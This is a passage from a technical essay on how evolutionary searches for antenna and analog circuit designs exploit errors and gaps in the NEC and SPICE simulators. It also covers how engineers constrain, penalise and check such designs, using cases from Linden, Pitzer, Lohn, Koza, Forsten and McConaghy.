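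The same project also shows that a strange shape need not be an artefact. Several runs produced a wide trapezoid with a sharp spike. Two simulated wires meet at a small angle at the tip of a spike, where NEC can be unreliable, but the antenna that passed the test had a very similar outline. Its measured VSWR was much lower than the simulated one, though the peaks and dips were at similar frequencies. The paper attributes the difference to the coarse approximations and to replacing a plate with wires, and these simplifications applied to every candidate.

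Linden reported a case of false gain from his experiments with tree antennas, in which each wire can branch into several others. He was looking for a feed with a 60° beam for the Arecibo radio telescope. Each wire was one segment, 0.075 wavelengths long, and the search could turn it freely within a nearly flat region. He gave the region some depth so that fewer wires would cross. Two preliminary winners had tangled shapes, smooth radiation patterns and a computed gain of 20.7 dBi.

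That figure is far too high for such a wide beam. An antenna that confined all its power to a beam 60° across in both directions would have a gain of roughly 10 or 11 dB. Lohn, Kraus and colleagues report in *Evolutionary Optimization of Yagi-Uda Antennas* that a Yagi Linden had evolved for the same telescope reached between 10.3 and 10.9 dB in simulation. Linden concluded that the tree antennas almost certainly had wires that touched at points other than their ends, and that their high gains were "in all likelihood false", but he thought the shape of the pattern was probably right.

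Linden based this diagnosis on the geometry and on what he knew of NEC2. He neither built the antennas nor reported a corrected simulation. It is also unclear how much the false gain helped them win. The telescope's specification called for high gain, so the error could have raised their scores, but the runs also rewarded beam width and low radiation to the sides, which NEC2 may have computed correctly. When he used tree antennas to cover the sky evenly, a task where uniform false gain does not improve the score, his confirmation runs averaged about 2,040, much worse than the 330 of the crooked-wire antenna he built. That is consistent with false gain having helped the telescope antennas, but the tasks differed in too many ways to prove it. The case supports his warning about poor encodings, and he recommended restricting future tree antennas to shapes that the simulator could handle.

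Pitzer's thesis reports an equally suspicious result as a success. He started from a Yagi that Lohn and colleagues had evolved using NEC2, which had a simulated gain of 10.51 dB at 251 MHz. His genetic algorithm varied the lengths and spacings of up to 14 rods, used NEC4 to evaluate about 100,000 designs per run, and selected for high gain and low VSWR. His best antenna was 1.68 m long, less than a third of the permitted length. Its simulated gain in NEC4 was 53.00 dB at 251 MHz, with a VSWR of 1.20. Pitzer described this as more than 500% of the earlier gain and concluded that the improvement validated his method.

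A gain of 53 dB is a factor of about 200,000, nearly 18,000 times the gain of the antenna he started from. At 251 MHz, even a perfectly efficient dish would have to be about 170 m across to match it. Supergain, in which strong fields build up close to a small antenna, does not credibly explain this figure. By the formula in Linden's thesis, supergain begins at roughly 5 dB for an antenna of this size. This antenna would exceed its threshold by almost 50 dB, whereas the supergain Yagi that Linden measured exceeded its own by about 7 dB.

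The cause is unknown, because Pitzer did not treat the gain as an error. Nearly touching wires are an unlikely explanation, because he required at least 6 cm between rods, which is 40 times the rod radius in the winning design. Supergain in wires simulated as lossless could explain part of the gain, and an incorrect input power could explain any amount of it. He also noted that his optimization software could not handle the complex numbers needed for impedance, which casts some doubt on the VSWR. Averaging the gain over all directions would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Nobody built the antenna, and its simulated gain is implausible, so it is probably a case of simulator exploitation that Pitzer did not recognise.

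The documentation of other antenna optimizers contains warnings and workarounds, but no failed designs. In 2020, the developers of Public Software Group's *automatik*, an evolutionary optimizer that works with NEC2, added a script that compensates for NEC2's errors by rescaling the gain to what a lossless antenna should show. According to the notes for PyPI's *Optimize antennas using NEC and a genetic algorithm*, NEC2 handles closely spaced parallel wires badly, and the package's author modelled one antenna with such wires only crudely, mainly for comparison. URE warns that a simplified ground model can produce abnormally high gains and is unsuitable for horizontal wires less than a fifth of a wavelength above the ground.

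Simulator errors can also make a good design look worse than it is. The PyPI package's developer modelled a log-periodic antenna, a row of nine rods of graded length, and found that the real antenna performed better than NEC predicted, so he did not write an optimizer for it. A search would tend to discard designs whose performance the simulator underestimates. Because nobody builds the discarded designs, these errors leave even less evidence than false gain does.

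## Where circuit simulators fail and what evolved circuits do there

SPICE usually solves its equations accurately, so its errors come mainly from what those equations leave out. A netlist contains only the parts someone wrote into it, and each simulated part follows its formula at any voltage or current, even one that would destroy the real component. A search that connects parts freely often produces circuits that operate outside the range where the formulas hold, and the fitness function may reward them for doing so.

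### How SPICE computes a circuit's behaviour

A node is a point where parts of the circuit connect. At every node, the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out, so SPICE sets up one equation per node, with the node voltages as the unknowns. If the circuit contains only resistors and sources, the equations are linear and SPICE solves them in one step, much as NEC solves for the currents on an antenna.

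Diodes and transistors make the equations nonlinear. They contain semiconductor junctions, whose current in the ideal case is

I = I_S (e^(V/V_T) − 1)

Here V is the voltage across the junction, I_S is the saturation current (a small constant), and V_T is the thermal voltage, 25.85 mV at 300 K. SPICE guesses a voltage, replaces the curve with its tangent there, solves the resulting linear equations, and repeats from the new voltage.

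Suppose a 5 V source feeds a diode through a 1 kΩ resistor, and I_S is 10⁻¹⁴ A. At a first guess of 0.7 V, the diode would pass about 5.7 mA, but the resistor would supply only 4.3 mA. Using the tangent to the diode's current-voltage curve at 0.7 V gives a new guess of 0.6935 V, and the next tangent gives 0.6926 V. The third step changes the voltage by only about 0.02 mV, so SPICE stops and reports the result as the operating point. For this calculation, SPICE treats capacitors as open circuits and inductors as plain wires. A DC sweep repeats the calculation for a series of input voltages, starting each iteration from the previous solution.

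Small-signal analysis replaces each component's curve with its tangent at the operating point, then calculates how the circuit responds to sine waves of different frequencies. A tangent never levels off, so the calculated output is proportional to the input at any amplitude. If an amplifier has a gain of 60 dB, which multiplies voltages by 1,000, SPICE reports a 1,000 V output for a 1 V input, even if the supply is 15 V. The real output would level off near the supply voltage, at an input of 15 mV or less. Engineers often choose a 1 V input because the output is then numerically equal to the gain, and they know not to read it as a voltage. A fitness function based on this number rewards high gain at one operating point, even if the amplifier works only over a narrow range of inputs.

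Transient analysis does show the flattening. SPICE advances in short time steps, uses the full transistor curves, and calculates each capacitor's current from the change in its voltage over the step. Solving the nonlinear equations again at every step takes time, so anyone running millions of simulations has a reason to prefer the other analyses.

### Unlimited current and power

The ideal junction in the example passes about 6 mA at 0.7 V. Every additional 60 mV or so multiplies the current by ten, so at 1.0 V the equation gives over 600 A. Practical transistor models usually include some series resistance, which limits the current. With 10 Ω in series, an extra 0.3 V adds at most 30 mA. But in standard SPICE models, a part never fails from excess current or heats up as it dissipates power. An ideal voltage source also holds its voltage whatever current the circuit draws.

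Forsten, a hobbyist who evolves circuits with the free simulator ngspice, evolved an inverter, a circuit whose output goes low when its input goes high. The search was limited to a 5 V supply and up to four transistors and resistors, and circuits scored well for switching at an input of 2.5 V. The winner switched correctly in simulation, but Forsten's plots of its currents showed that it drew up to 200 mA from the supply and up to 210 mA through the control terminal of one small transistor, which he thought would probably destroy a real one. SPICE had calculated these currents, but the fitness function ignored them, so the fault was a requirement missing from the fitness function. For the later circuits in *building an evolved voltage reference*, he added input current to the tests.

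An amplifier evolved at NASA's Ames Research Center has a similar problem. In *A Parallel Genetic Algorithm for Automated Electronic Circuit Design*, Lohn, Colombano and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm ten times, with 6 million simulations per run and a target gain of 100 dB. The score summed the shortfall in gain, the steady output voltage with no input (the bias), and the nonlinearity of the response. The best amplifier reached 85.41 dB, a factor of 18,642, but its bias was 5.44 V instead of zero and it dissipated 8.17 W.

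By Ohm's law, a steady 5.44 V across the 10 Ω load requires 0.54 A, and drawing 0.54 A from the 15 V supply takes about 8.2 W. Nearly all the power therefore goes into maintaining an unwanted output voltage. The last transistor drops the other 9.6 V and must dissipate about 5 W as heat, but small plastic-cased transistors are typically rated below 1 W.

Lohn and colleagues named power dissipation as one of four objectives, but the error sum they describe contains only the other three. They judged from detailed simulations that their evolved circuits were "suitable for physical implementation", while acknowledging that practical amplifiers must meet about a dozen specifications. A power transistor with a heat sink might make this circuit work. They report no measurements, so the evidence is a suspicious pair of published figures, which again suggest that a requirement was omitted.

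The high gain itself is probably not a small-signal artifact, because a transient simulation with a 1 µV input also showed an amplified, inverted output. But the usable range is narrow, since an input of only 0.3 mV would move the output from 5.44 V to zero.

This score resembled the one in earlier amplifier work by John Koza, the computer scientist who developed genetic programming. By 2004, Koza's group was scoring amplifiers on 16 quantities measured in five test circuits. Sapargaliyev's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Design of Analogue Circuits* (Brunel University, 2011), describes an operational amplifier that the group evolved in 2004. It had 31 components, took about 77 million evaluations to evolve, and almost met its specification. The longer list of tests leaves a search fewer ways to score well with an impractical amplifier, whether or not Koza was right that such circuits are human-competitive.

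### Identical transistors, perfect coils and missing capacitance

In SPICE, two transistors that share a model are identical and, by default, at the same temperature, but real transistors differ. By the junction equation, a 10% difference in saturation current changes the voltage needed for a given current by about 2.5 mV. Warming a silicon junction by 1 °C changes that voltage by roughly 2 mV.

These figures matter for circuits that calculate with voltages. Sapargaliyev compares three circuits whose output should follow the cube of the input. A patented human design had an average error of 7.1 mV, an earlier evolved circuit 0.99 mV, and the one evolved for the thesis 0.29 mV. The last figure is smaller than the voltage change that about a tenth of a degree can cause in two junctions. A built circuit could plausibly achieve it only if the transistors match very closely or the design cancels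 their differences, as many human designs do. Sapargaliyev set out to find new designs first and left their tolerance of component variation for later work. No measurement shows that the evolved circuit depends on perfect matching, so the problem remains only a possibility.

SPICE's inductors are also ideal unless the netlist adds their losses. Lohn and colleagues evolved a filter that had to pass signals below 1,000 Hz with no more than 0.01 dB of loss and reduce those above 2,000 Hz by at least 63.5 dB. The best circuit from ten runs met both limits in simulation. One of its inductors was 0.77 H, which takes a long coil of wire that often has tens of ohms of resistance or more. The filter sits between a 1 kΩ source and a 1 kΩ load, so 2.3 Ω of wire resistance in series between them would lower the output at low frequencies by 0.01 dB, the whole allowance.

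An engineer could compensate for a constant loss, but coil resistance also changes the shape of the filter's response. The error varies between candidates because they contain different inductors, so the search could have favoured designs with large errors. There is no evidence that it did, so the published filter again illustrates only a risk.

Wiring adds capacitance that the netlist does not contain. Transistor models normally include the capacitance inside the transistor, but any two nearby conductors also form a small capacitor. In an inverting amplifier, a capacitance between output and input acts at the input like a capacitance larger by a factor of roughly the gain. Stray capacitance of 2 pF across the 85 dB amplifier would therefore act at the input like 2 pF × 18,642, or about 37 nF. Together with the 10 Ω source resistance, it would start to reduce the gain at about 430 kHz. The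 simulated amplifier's bandwidth was 283 kHz, so a few picofarads of stray capacitance could noticeably reduce it. Elsewhere in a high-gain circuit, stray capacitance can feed a signal back in phase and make the circuit oscillate.

### Floating nodes and helper resistors

A node needs a path to ground that can carry steady current, or its equation has no unique solution. SPICE treats capacitors as open circuits when it computes the operating point, so if a node connects only to two capacitors, no current flows there at any voltage. Every voltage then satisfies the equation, and the simulation may fail.

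Random netlists often contain such floating nodes. According to Sapargaliyev, Koza's group gave every node a path to ground through a resistance of about 1 GΩ, which reduced invalid circuits to 2% or less. SPICE also adds a conductance across each semiconductor junction, normally 10⁻¹² siemens (1 TΩ), to help the iteration converge.

These additions can hold a node at a steady voltage in simulation when its voltage would drift in the built circuit. A current of 1 nA through 1 GΩ shifts the voltage by 1 V, and dirt or moisture on a circuit board can leak that much. A transistor controlled by such a node could be fully off in SPICE but partly on in reality. A search could plausibly exploit this difference, but Sapargaliyev describes Koza's resistors only as a way to simulate more circuits and reports no false score caused by them.

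Very small resistors can also help SPICE converge. Lohn and colleagues put 1 µΩ resistors in their filter for this purpose and advised readers to ignore them. Ignoring them is reasonable in this filter, since even 1 A would produce only 1 µV across one. But a 1 µΩ resistor has 10¹⁸ times the conductance of the 1 TΩ resistors that SPICE itself adds. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so when both conductances appear in the same sum, the smaller one is lost to rounding. A node that depends on it is then floating again.

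Floating nodes can also store charge, which makes a circuit appear to work for a short time. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes an evolved NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high. The gate gave the right outputs when its inputs changed over microseconds and wrong ones when they changed over seconds. The group evolved several circuits that worked only if the inputs switched faster than the charge drained away. A longer SPICE simulation predicted the failure, so the fault was in the incomplete fitness test rather than the simulator.

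### Circuits with more than one operating point

Some nonlinear circuits have several sets of voltages that satisfy all the node equations, and SPICE reports whichever one its iteration reaches. That solution may be unstable, and the operating-point calculation does not test for this. For example, when two transistors are connected so that each can switch the other off, the equations can have a solution with both partly on, but in a built circuit the slightest disturbance would leave one on and the other off.

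Forsten evolved a voltage reference, a circuit that should produce the same output voltage whatever its supply voltage. One evolved circuit appeared to work when he swept the supply from 4 to 10 V. When he started the sweep at 0 V, SPICE reported almost no output over the whole range, including between 4 and 10 V.

He traced the change to the starting voltage. Sweeps that began below 3.8441 V gave almost zero output, and those that began at 3.8443 V or above gave the good result. A sweep that began at 3.8442 V gave a third curve. The favourable sweep, from 4 V, began only about 0.16 V above the point where the result changed.

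Forsten called this a SPICE bug, but the evolved reference may really have had two states. Voltage references often do. In one state the circuit works, and in the other no current flows and nothing starts it. Engineers commonly add a start-up circuit to force the reference out of the second state. If the evolved reference had both, each sweep may have been correct for its starting point, because SPICE begins each calculation from the previous solution. A real supply rises from zero at switch-on, so the sweep from 0 V would better predict how the real circuit behaves, and the reference might never start.

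How to classify this case depends on which explanation is correct. If the good result was a false solution, the circuit's score depended on a simulator error. If both states were real, the score omitted the requirement that the circuit start. Forsten wrote that he did not know which output was correct, and he did not build the circuit. The disagreement between simulations is well documented, but nobody has measured which one was right.

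### Transistor models outside their usual range

Engineers fit a transistor model to measurements made under certain conditions, and the model becomes less reliable outside them. Conventional designs mostly avoid this problem, as Terry, Marcus and colleagues explain in *GPIC*, because a designer normally applies a steady voltage that places each transistor on a nearly straight part of its curve, and the signal then moves it only slightly. An evolutionary search can settle on any steady voltages that give a high score. Discussing circuits evolved on physical transistor arrays, Terry and colleagues warn that those using devices outside their intended range are unlikely to behave consistently at different temperatures or on different chips. In a simulator, the model may also be wrong in that range, even for the average device.

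The netlist of Forsten's doubtful reference shows how this can arise. An NPN transistor normally carries current from its collector to its emitter, with the collector at the higher voltage. One NPN transistor in the evolved circuit has its emitter connected directly to the positive supply and its collector to the output. No steady voltage in the circuit can exceed the supply, so this transistor can conduct only backwards.

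Forsten's model of the transistor, a common 2N3904, covers reverse operation only crudely. It gives a reverse current gain of 0.74, compared with 416 forwards, and sets several parameters for reverse leakage and high reverse current to zero. It also has no parameter for junction breakdown. In a real 2N3904, the base-emitter junction can break down at a reverse voltage of about 6 V, and Forsten's sweep went up to 10 V. He did not report the voltages that would show whether the junction reached its limit. The backwards transistor may be unrelated to the jump in the output, but an engineer reading this netlist would have good reason to doubt the simulation.

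### A fast simulator with a measurable failure rate

In *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, Žaloudek and Sekanina evolved logic circuits directly from transistors and chose a simpler simulator than SPICE. It replaced voltages with six levels: strong and weak versions of 1 and 0, disconnected, and undefined. For a four-input gate, it ran about 209 times as fast as SPICE. A circuit received a perfect score if it produced the right output for every combination of inputs. They then checked the results in SPICE and counted how often the simpler simulator had been wrong.

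The percentages in this table are shares of all runs.

| Circuit | Maximum transistors | Runs | Perfect score in fast simulator | Correct in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable NAND/NOR gate | 10 | 100 | 100% | 33% |
| Two-input multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100% | 49% |
| Two-input multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95% | 19% |
| One-bit adder | 30 | 20 | 85% | 20% |
| One-bit adder | 25 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
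| One-bit adder | 23 | 20 | 10% | 0% |
| One-bit adder | 21 | 20 | 5% | 0% |

If SPICE was right, every circuit that passed the fast simulator but failed in SPICE got its perfect score because of an error in the fast simulator. This is a clear case of simulator exploitation, though only a second simulator confirmed it. Most of the faulty NAND/NOR gates were nearly correct. In 55% of runs, the evolved gate gave the wrong output for just one of its eight input combinations.

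The failures became more common when Žaloudek and Sekanina allowed fewer transistors. About half of the multiplexers with perfect scores worked in SPICE when the limit was 15 transistors, but only a fifth did when it was 8. A likely reason is that working circuits are rarer under a tight limit, so a larger share of the perfect scores are false. The adders show the same trend, but only three of them achieved perfect scores at the two tightest limits combined, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

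The fast simulator could still be worthwhile. If it ran 200 times as fast as SPICE on the NAND/NOR gate and a third of the results were correct, a search using it would produce correct gates much faster than one using SPICE throughout, even with the final checks included. However, it produced no correct circuits for the smallest adders.

### Accurate simulations of incomplete tests

Several evolved circuits failed when their designers simulated them under conditions that the fitness function had not covered. SPICE was accurate enough to reveal these failures, so their cause was requirements missing from the fitness function rather than simulator errors. In each case below, the people who evolved the circuit or worked with it reported the problem.

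Stoica and colleagues described an evolved OR gate, a circuit whose output should be high whenever at least one input is high. During evolution, SPICE applied the four possible input combinations in a single order, which left out most of the transitions between them. The gate responded well to that sequence, but when the group simulated all the possible transitions, the output was very slow to fall.

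An evolved AND gate from the same group failed when it had to drive another gate. Its inputs were connected to the main current paths of its transistors, where current can flow from input to output. In the original test, the gate drove a fixed capacitor, and ideal sources at its inputs could supply any current it needed. Another logic gate could not, so the steady output voltage deteriorated when the gate drove a copy of itself. Connecting inputs only to the transistors' control terminals, which draw almost no steady current, prevented the problem and shortened evolution by almost a factor of ten.

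Sapargaliyev encountered a similar failure between test points when evolving a circuit to measure time intervals. He scored candidates on five test pulses. The best circuit performed well on those, but a check with 1,000 pulses across the range from 0 to 4 V showed that it was wrong between them. He solved this by using more pulses during evolution.

### Evolved circuits on real hardware

Only one of the high-scoring circuits discussed here is reported to have failed on physical hardware. In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) evolved an AND gate in SPICE for a programmable chip, on which electronic switches connect the transistors in different ways. They did about 20 runs, each with 30 circuits over 30 generations, and presented two of the best circuits from a final generation. One worked when they loaded it onto the chip. The other had the highest fitness, partly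 because the score rewarded a higher voltage for logic 1, but it did not respond correctly on the chip.

The AND gate's failure was measured, but its cause is unknown. Stoica and colleagues list possible reasons for such mismatches, including simplified transistor models, missing information about how the chip was made, poor convergence, and unknown charges at the start of a simulation, but they do not say which one affected this gate. A circuit evolved on the chip also failed in SPICE, so the simulation differed from the chip even when no search had selected for SPICE's errors. The failed AND gate is therefore strong evidence of a reality gap but weaker evidence of simulator exploitation.

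The same group later manufactured an evolved gate as a dedicated circuit on a chip. It acts as a NAND gate with a 3.3 V supply and as a NOR gate with a 1.8 V supply. In the 2004 work, Stoica and colleagues used what they had learned from the earlier failures by testing every input change that should alter the output, connecting inputs only to control terminals, and simulating 1.5 seconds of operation to exclude gates that relied on stored charge. They used a simplified transistor model during evolution and checked the winner with the manufacturer's more detailed one. The manufactured gate behaved much as the simulations had predicted.

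Forsten changed his tests for the next voltage reference, which he also built. In every simulation, he slightly varied the start and end of the supply sweep and added a sudden 10 V step in the input. He scored the stability of the output and let the search choose its voltage, but required at least 1 V, because a dead circuit with a constant output of zero would otherwise have received a perfect score. After 30 minutes, the search had produced a reference with only three transistors.

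SPICE predicted an output of 1.42 V, and Forsten measured 1.362 V, about 4% less. Some of that difference may come from the resistors, because he used 1 kΩ ones instead of the 800 Ω ones in the design. In a freezer at about −20 °C, the output rose to 1.47 V, a change of nearly 3 mV per degree, which he considered poor for a voltage reference. The circuit's response to changes in the supply closely resembled the simulation.

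## Keeping the search within the simulator's valid range

An engineer who knows which kinds of designs a simulator fails on can keep the search away from them. For example, the program can exclude designs with nearly touching wires or floating nodes before simulating them. The engineer has to decide where in the program to impose such limits and how much freedom to leave the search.

Linden recommends first listing the problem's constraints, including the limits of the simulator. For a wire antenna, the list would include NEC's rules on segments and spacing as well as the maximum size and the number of wires. He advises noting whether each limit comes from physics, the simulator or intuition, and being suspicious of the intuitive ones, because a genetic algorithm often finds answers where nobody expects them.

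A constraint that isn't on the list is easily left out of the program too. Linden wrote that every design his encodings could express met the constraints. That was true of the limits on the crooked-wire antenna's size and number of wires, but its encoding didn't prevent two wires from crossing.

### Encodings, checks and penalties

Linden prefers to enforce limits in the encoding, so that no string of genes can describe an invalid design. Suppose two dimensions, X and Y, must add up to less than 35. Many combinations would break this rule if each gene set its dimension directly, so Linden has the first gene set X and the second set Y as a fraction of what remains. The genes 15 and 0.4 then mean X = 15 and Y = 0.4 × (35 − 15) = 8. A small drawback is that the meaning of the second gene now depends on the first. A child that inherits 0.4 from this parent and X = 30 from another gets Y = 2 instead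 of 8.

A well-chosen restriction can also speed up the search, as Stoica and colleagues found when they connected the inputs of their logic gates only to control terminals. An encoding can also enforce a limit by accident. Linden's five-bit coordinates placed the ends of the wires on a grid with steps of about 3 mm, so no wire could be shorter than three times its radius unless its two ends coincided. His later encoding used real-numbered coordinates, which made very short wires possible.

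Some limits are awkward to encode. Linden's example is a chain of ten resistors, each between 1 and 100 Ω, whose total must not exceed 500 Ω. It is simpler to let each resistor vary freely within its range, add up the values before simulating, and skip any design over the limit. If all values are equally likely, slightly more than half of the random designs exceed 500 Ω, so this check would avoid about half the simulations in the first generation.

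*A novel tree-based representation for evolving analog circuits* (Shi, Minku and Yao, 2022) describes programs that discard invalid circuits, repair them or penalize them. Discarding is simple but may reduce the variety of the first population. Shi and colleagues chose repair. Their encoding numbers each connection point in a circuit, and a number that occurs only once belongs to a terminal that is connected to nothing. The program changes such numbers until every terminal is connected to another.

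This check misses some floating nodes. For example, a point that joins only two capacitors passes because it appears twice. Another repair method attaches loose terminals to a large resistor, which carries the same risk as Koza's helper resistors.

Linden gives two rules for penalties. Larger violations should be penalised more than smaller ones, and the score should clearly distinguish an invalid design from a poor one. A flat penalty breaks the first rule. It gives resistor chains of 510 Ω and 900 Ω the same score, so selection doesn't favour the one that is nearly valid. If almost all the early candidates are invalid, nothing guides the search until it finds a valid one by chance.

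A flat penalty can also break the second rule if the engineer sets it at the wrong level. Suppose Linden had given every crooked-wire antenna with crossing wires a score of 10,000. Lower scores were better, and his winner scored about 330, but his random antennas averaged about 22,000. By the distribution he fitted to them, about 95% scored worse than 10,000. In the first generation, antennas with crossing wires would have outranked nearly all the valid ones and become parents.

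A penalty of 1,000,000, plus 1,000 for every millimetre by which two wires are too close, would satisfy both rules. Valid antennas score far below 1,000,000, so they rank ahead of invalid ones, and invalid antennas with smaller violations rank ahead of those with larger ones. A flat penalty is sometimes enough, as it was for negative resistance in the search for the F-5 tail antenna.

### A check for wires that pass too close

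A simple geometric check, a minimum spacing between wires, can be tested on Linden's seven-wire antenna. Linden lists no minimum spacing among NEC2's limits, so the threshold is a matter of judgement. A minimum of six radii, or three diameters, would fit the advice in URE's guide to keep parallel wires several diameters apart. The wire has a radius of 1 mm, so the axes of any two wires would have to be at least 6 mm apart.

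For each pair of wires, the program computes the shortest distance between their axes:

d = min |(A + s·u) − (B + t·v)|, for s and t between 0 and 1

A and B are the starting points of the two wires, and u and v are the vectors from each wire's start to its end. The program skips pairs that share an end point, because their distance is always zero. Seven wires joined end to end form 21 pairs, of which 6 share an end point, so 15 remain. Computing 15 distances takes a tiny fraction of the few seconds NEC2 needed for a simulation.

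By Linden's coordinates, the second and fourth wires come closest to each other, at 10.0 mm, and the antenna passes the check. The check would reject antennas whose wires cross without connecting or run close enough to push each other's current to one side. If Linden was right that his tree antennas had wires touching away from their ends, it would probably have rejected those too.

The first rule misses the 10° bend between the fourth and fifth wires, which share an end point and overlap for the first 12 mm. A second rule could require an angle of at least 20° at every bend, which would keep the centre of a 12 mm segment about two radii from the axis of the neighbouring wire. But this rule would reject the antenna that Linden built, whose pattern NEC2 had predicted reasonably well. Imposing the rule therefore excludes some working antennas, but without it the search could use even sharper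 bends.

The check also ignores the metal sheet under the antenna, which acts electrically like a mirror. A wire 2 mm above the sheet is only 4 mm from its reflection, so a complete check would include the reflected wires. The check doesn't help with errors unrelated to spacing, either. Pitzer's antenna, with its implausible gain of 53 dB, would pass easily because its rods were at least 40 radii apart.

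The simulator's error continues above the 6 mm threshold. If bringing two wires closer together falsely raises the score, selection will tend to push them to just over 6 mm apart. A winning antenna with several wires at almost exactly that spacing would therefore deserve suspicion, even though it passed the spacing check.

### One patch at a time

Engineers often learn that a constraint is missing only when a winning design would have violated it. In *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, McConaghy and Gielen give the example of circuits with too many long, narrow transistors, which score well in simulation but are useless in practice. Engineers can fix this by limiting the ratio of width to length and rerunning the search, but noticing and correcting each such problem takes time. McConaghy and Gielen expect more of these problems when the search varies the connections as well as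 the component sizes, because it can then reach many more designs.

The earlier arithmetic shows why one patch may not be enough. Suppose a simulator has three separate faults that add 10, 8 and 6 to a design's score, and each affects one design in 1,000. A search of 10,000 designs will include about ten with each fault. On average, the best design in each group scores about 11.7, 9.7 and 7.7, while the best sound design scores about 4.3. The first run will almost always return a design with the largest fault. If the engineer blocks that fault and repeats the run, the winner will usually have the second fault, and once that is blocked too, the third. Only the fourth run is likely to return a sound design, and the engineer can't tell from the first three results how many faults remain.

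Patches that target a symptom are especially easy to get around. The F-5 designer's rule caught only negative resistance. An error that changed a resistance from 20 Ω to 50 Ω would pass the rule and make a poor match look perfect. If the engineer knows which geometry causes such errors, a limit on that geometry would exclude both plausible false values and impossible ones.

### Building circuits from trusted parts

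An engineer can restrict the search to structures that designers already trust, instead of excluding known faults. McConaghy, Palmers, Gielen and Steyaert did this for operational amplifiers with MOJITO, a program they presented in *Simultaneous multi-topology multi-objective sizing across thousands of analog circuit topologies* (2007). MOJITO searches over component sizes and topologies (the patterns of connections in a circuit) together, and uses SPICE to calculate performance.

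*Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*, a patent (McConaghy, 2013), explains how the library works. The smallest blocks are single components, such as transistors and capacitors. Larger blocks either join smaller ones in a fixed arrangement or offer a choice between alternatives, such as one amplifying stage or two. The number of topologies grows quickly because independent choices multiply. For example, a choice of three input stages and four loads makes twelve amplifiers. About 30 blocks give 3,528 topologies, compared with 24 and 64 in two earlier programs that also used only trusted circuits. Adding a family of symmetrical amplifiers raised the total to 101,904.

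Even in a trusted topology, component sizes can take transistors outside the range where their models are reliable. MOJITO's search therefore varies currents and voltages instead of transistor widths, which lets the program check each transistor's operating region with simple arithmetic. The program then looks up the widths in a table built from 350,000 simulated operating points for each of the two transistor types.

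At first, the program always chose a valid circuit over an invalid one, and the first valid topology tended to take over the population. Complex amplifiers died out within a few generations because they had more values to set correctly before they worked at all. McConaghy solved this by adjusting the sizes of each new circuit until it passed three tests, and only then letting it compete. The first test is the arithmetic check on the transistors, which typically took 1,000 to 3,000 attempts but no simulation. The second repeats the check in SPICE and took 100 to 300 attempts. The third requires a minimum performance and took 300 to 1,000 attempts.

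Palmers, McConaghy and colleagues (2009) tested the larger library with six objectives in *Massively multi-topology sizing of analog integrated circuits*. The search returned 17,438 designs, and any design that beat another on one objective was worse than it on some other. The designs covered 152 topologies, and 59 designs, spread over 12 topologies, outperformed a reference circuit designed by an expert. These results come from SPICE simulations. They show that a restricted search can find competitive designs, but they don't test the accuracy of SPICE.

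### What the restrictions cost

*Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) calls MOJITO's circuits "trustworthy by construction" and reports that MOJITO runs orders of magnitude faster than free-form systems. But its search can't find a topology outside its library. McConaghy's patent compares the approaches as follows, where "New functions" means that an engineer can apply the method to a new kind of circuit just by changing the tests.

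| Approach | New functions | New structures | Trustworthy | Wide choice of topologies | Reasonable computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form evolution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Free-form evolution with some circuit knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Choice among a few known circuits | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MOJITO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted blocks with tracked changes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

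MOJITO's inventor made these judgements, and the last row is the most debatable. The method in that row lets the search depart from the trusted blocks, but the program records each departure and rewards it only if performance improves. A departure that exploits a simulator error also improves the simulated performance, so the rule doesn't exclude it. However, the engineer can see from the record which parts of the circuit are new, and those are much quicker to examine than an entire unfamiliar circuit.

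The cost of a failed design partly determines how much novelty is worth risking. According to McConaghy and Gielen, the masks for manufacturing a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and chip designers prefer topologies that have already worked in several generations of manufacturing. They usually create new ones by modifying old ones. A wire antenna costs little to build, so Linden could risk a shape that would not have been in any library of familiar antennas.

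Restricting the search to trusted parts also requires that such parts exist. Shi and colleagues evolved a pulse generator with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Few researchers had tried to automate the design of analog memristor circuits, and designing them by hand is slow. In simulation, the evolved circuit was more compact and energy-efficient than existing manual designs, and a search restricted to parts from those designs might have missed it.

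## Checking a winning design with convergence tests, power balance and a second solver

A winning design's score can be wrong even if the search avoided the simulator's known faults. A run may take tens of thousands of simulations, but it leaves only a few designs worth building, so the engineer can check those few with methods that would be far too slow to use inside the search.

Several finalists are worth checking. In the earlier example of a fault that adds 10 to one score in 1,000, about ten faulty designs take the top places in a search of 10,000. An engineer who worked down the ranking with a test that exposed the fault would reach a sound design at about the eleventh check. Its true quality would average 3.4, compared with about 1.35 for the winner. In an evolutionary run, the leading designs may all descend from one faulty ancestor, so taking finalists from separate runs is safer.

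### Refining the segments

The check that takes the least effort is a convergence test, which uses the same simulator. The engineer simulates the antenna with more and more segments until the changes in the results are too small to matter. URE recommends adding 50% more segments each time and noting the maximum gain and the feed impedance. NEC's running time grows with the square of the number of segments, so the first two such steps take about 2.3 and 5.1 times as long as the original simulation.

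The antenna modeller L. B. Cebik showed how misleading a coarse model can be. Cebik, in *Converging Toward Excellence*, simulated a lopsided triangle of wire in NEC2:

| Segments | Gain (dBi) | Feed resistance (Ω) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.33 | 62.1 |
| 33 | 2.87 | 48.0 |
| 44 | 2.45 | 44.1 |
| 66 | 2.24 | 41.8 |
| 88 | 2.19 | 41.2 |

Cebik's coarsest model of a lopsided triangular antenna, whose segments were longer than the recommended maximum, overstated the gain by about 2 dB. The results for a symmetrical triangle converged with far fewer segments. Modelling the lopsided triangle's source differently also made its results change far less as segments were added. Evolved wire antennas are often asymmetrical, so they may need more segments than a textbook antenna of the same size.

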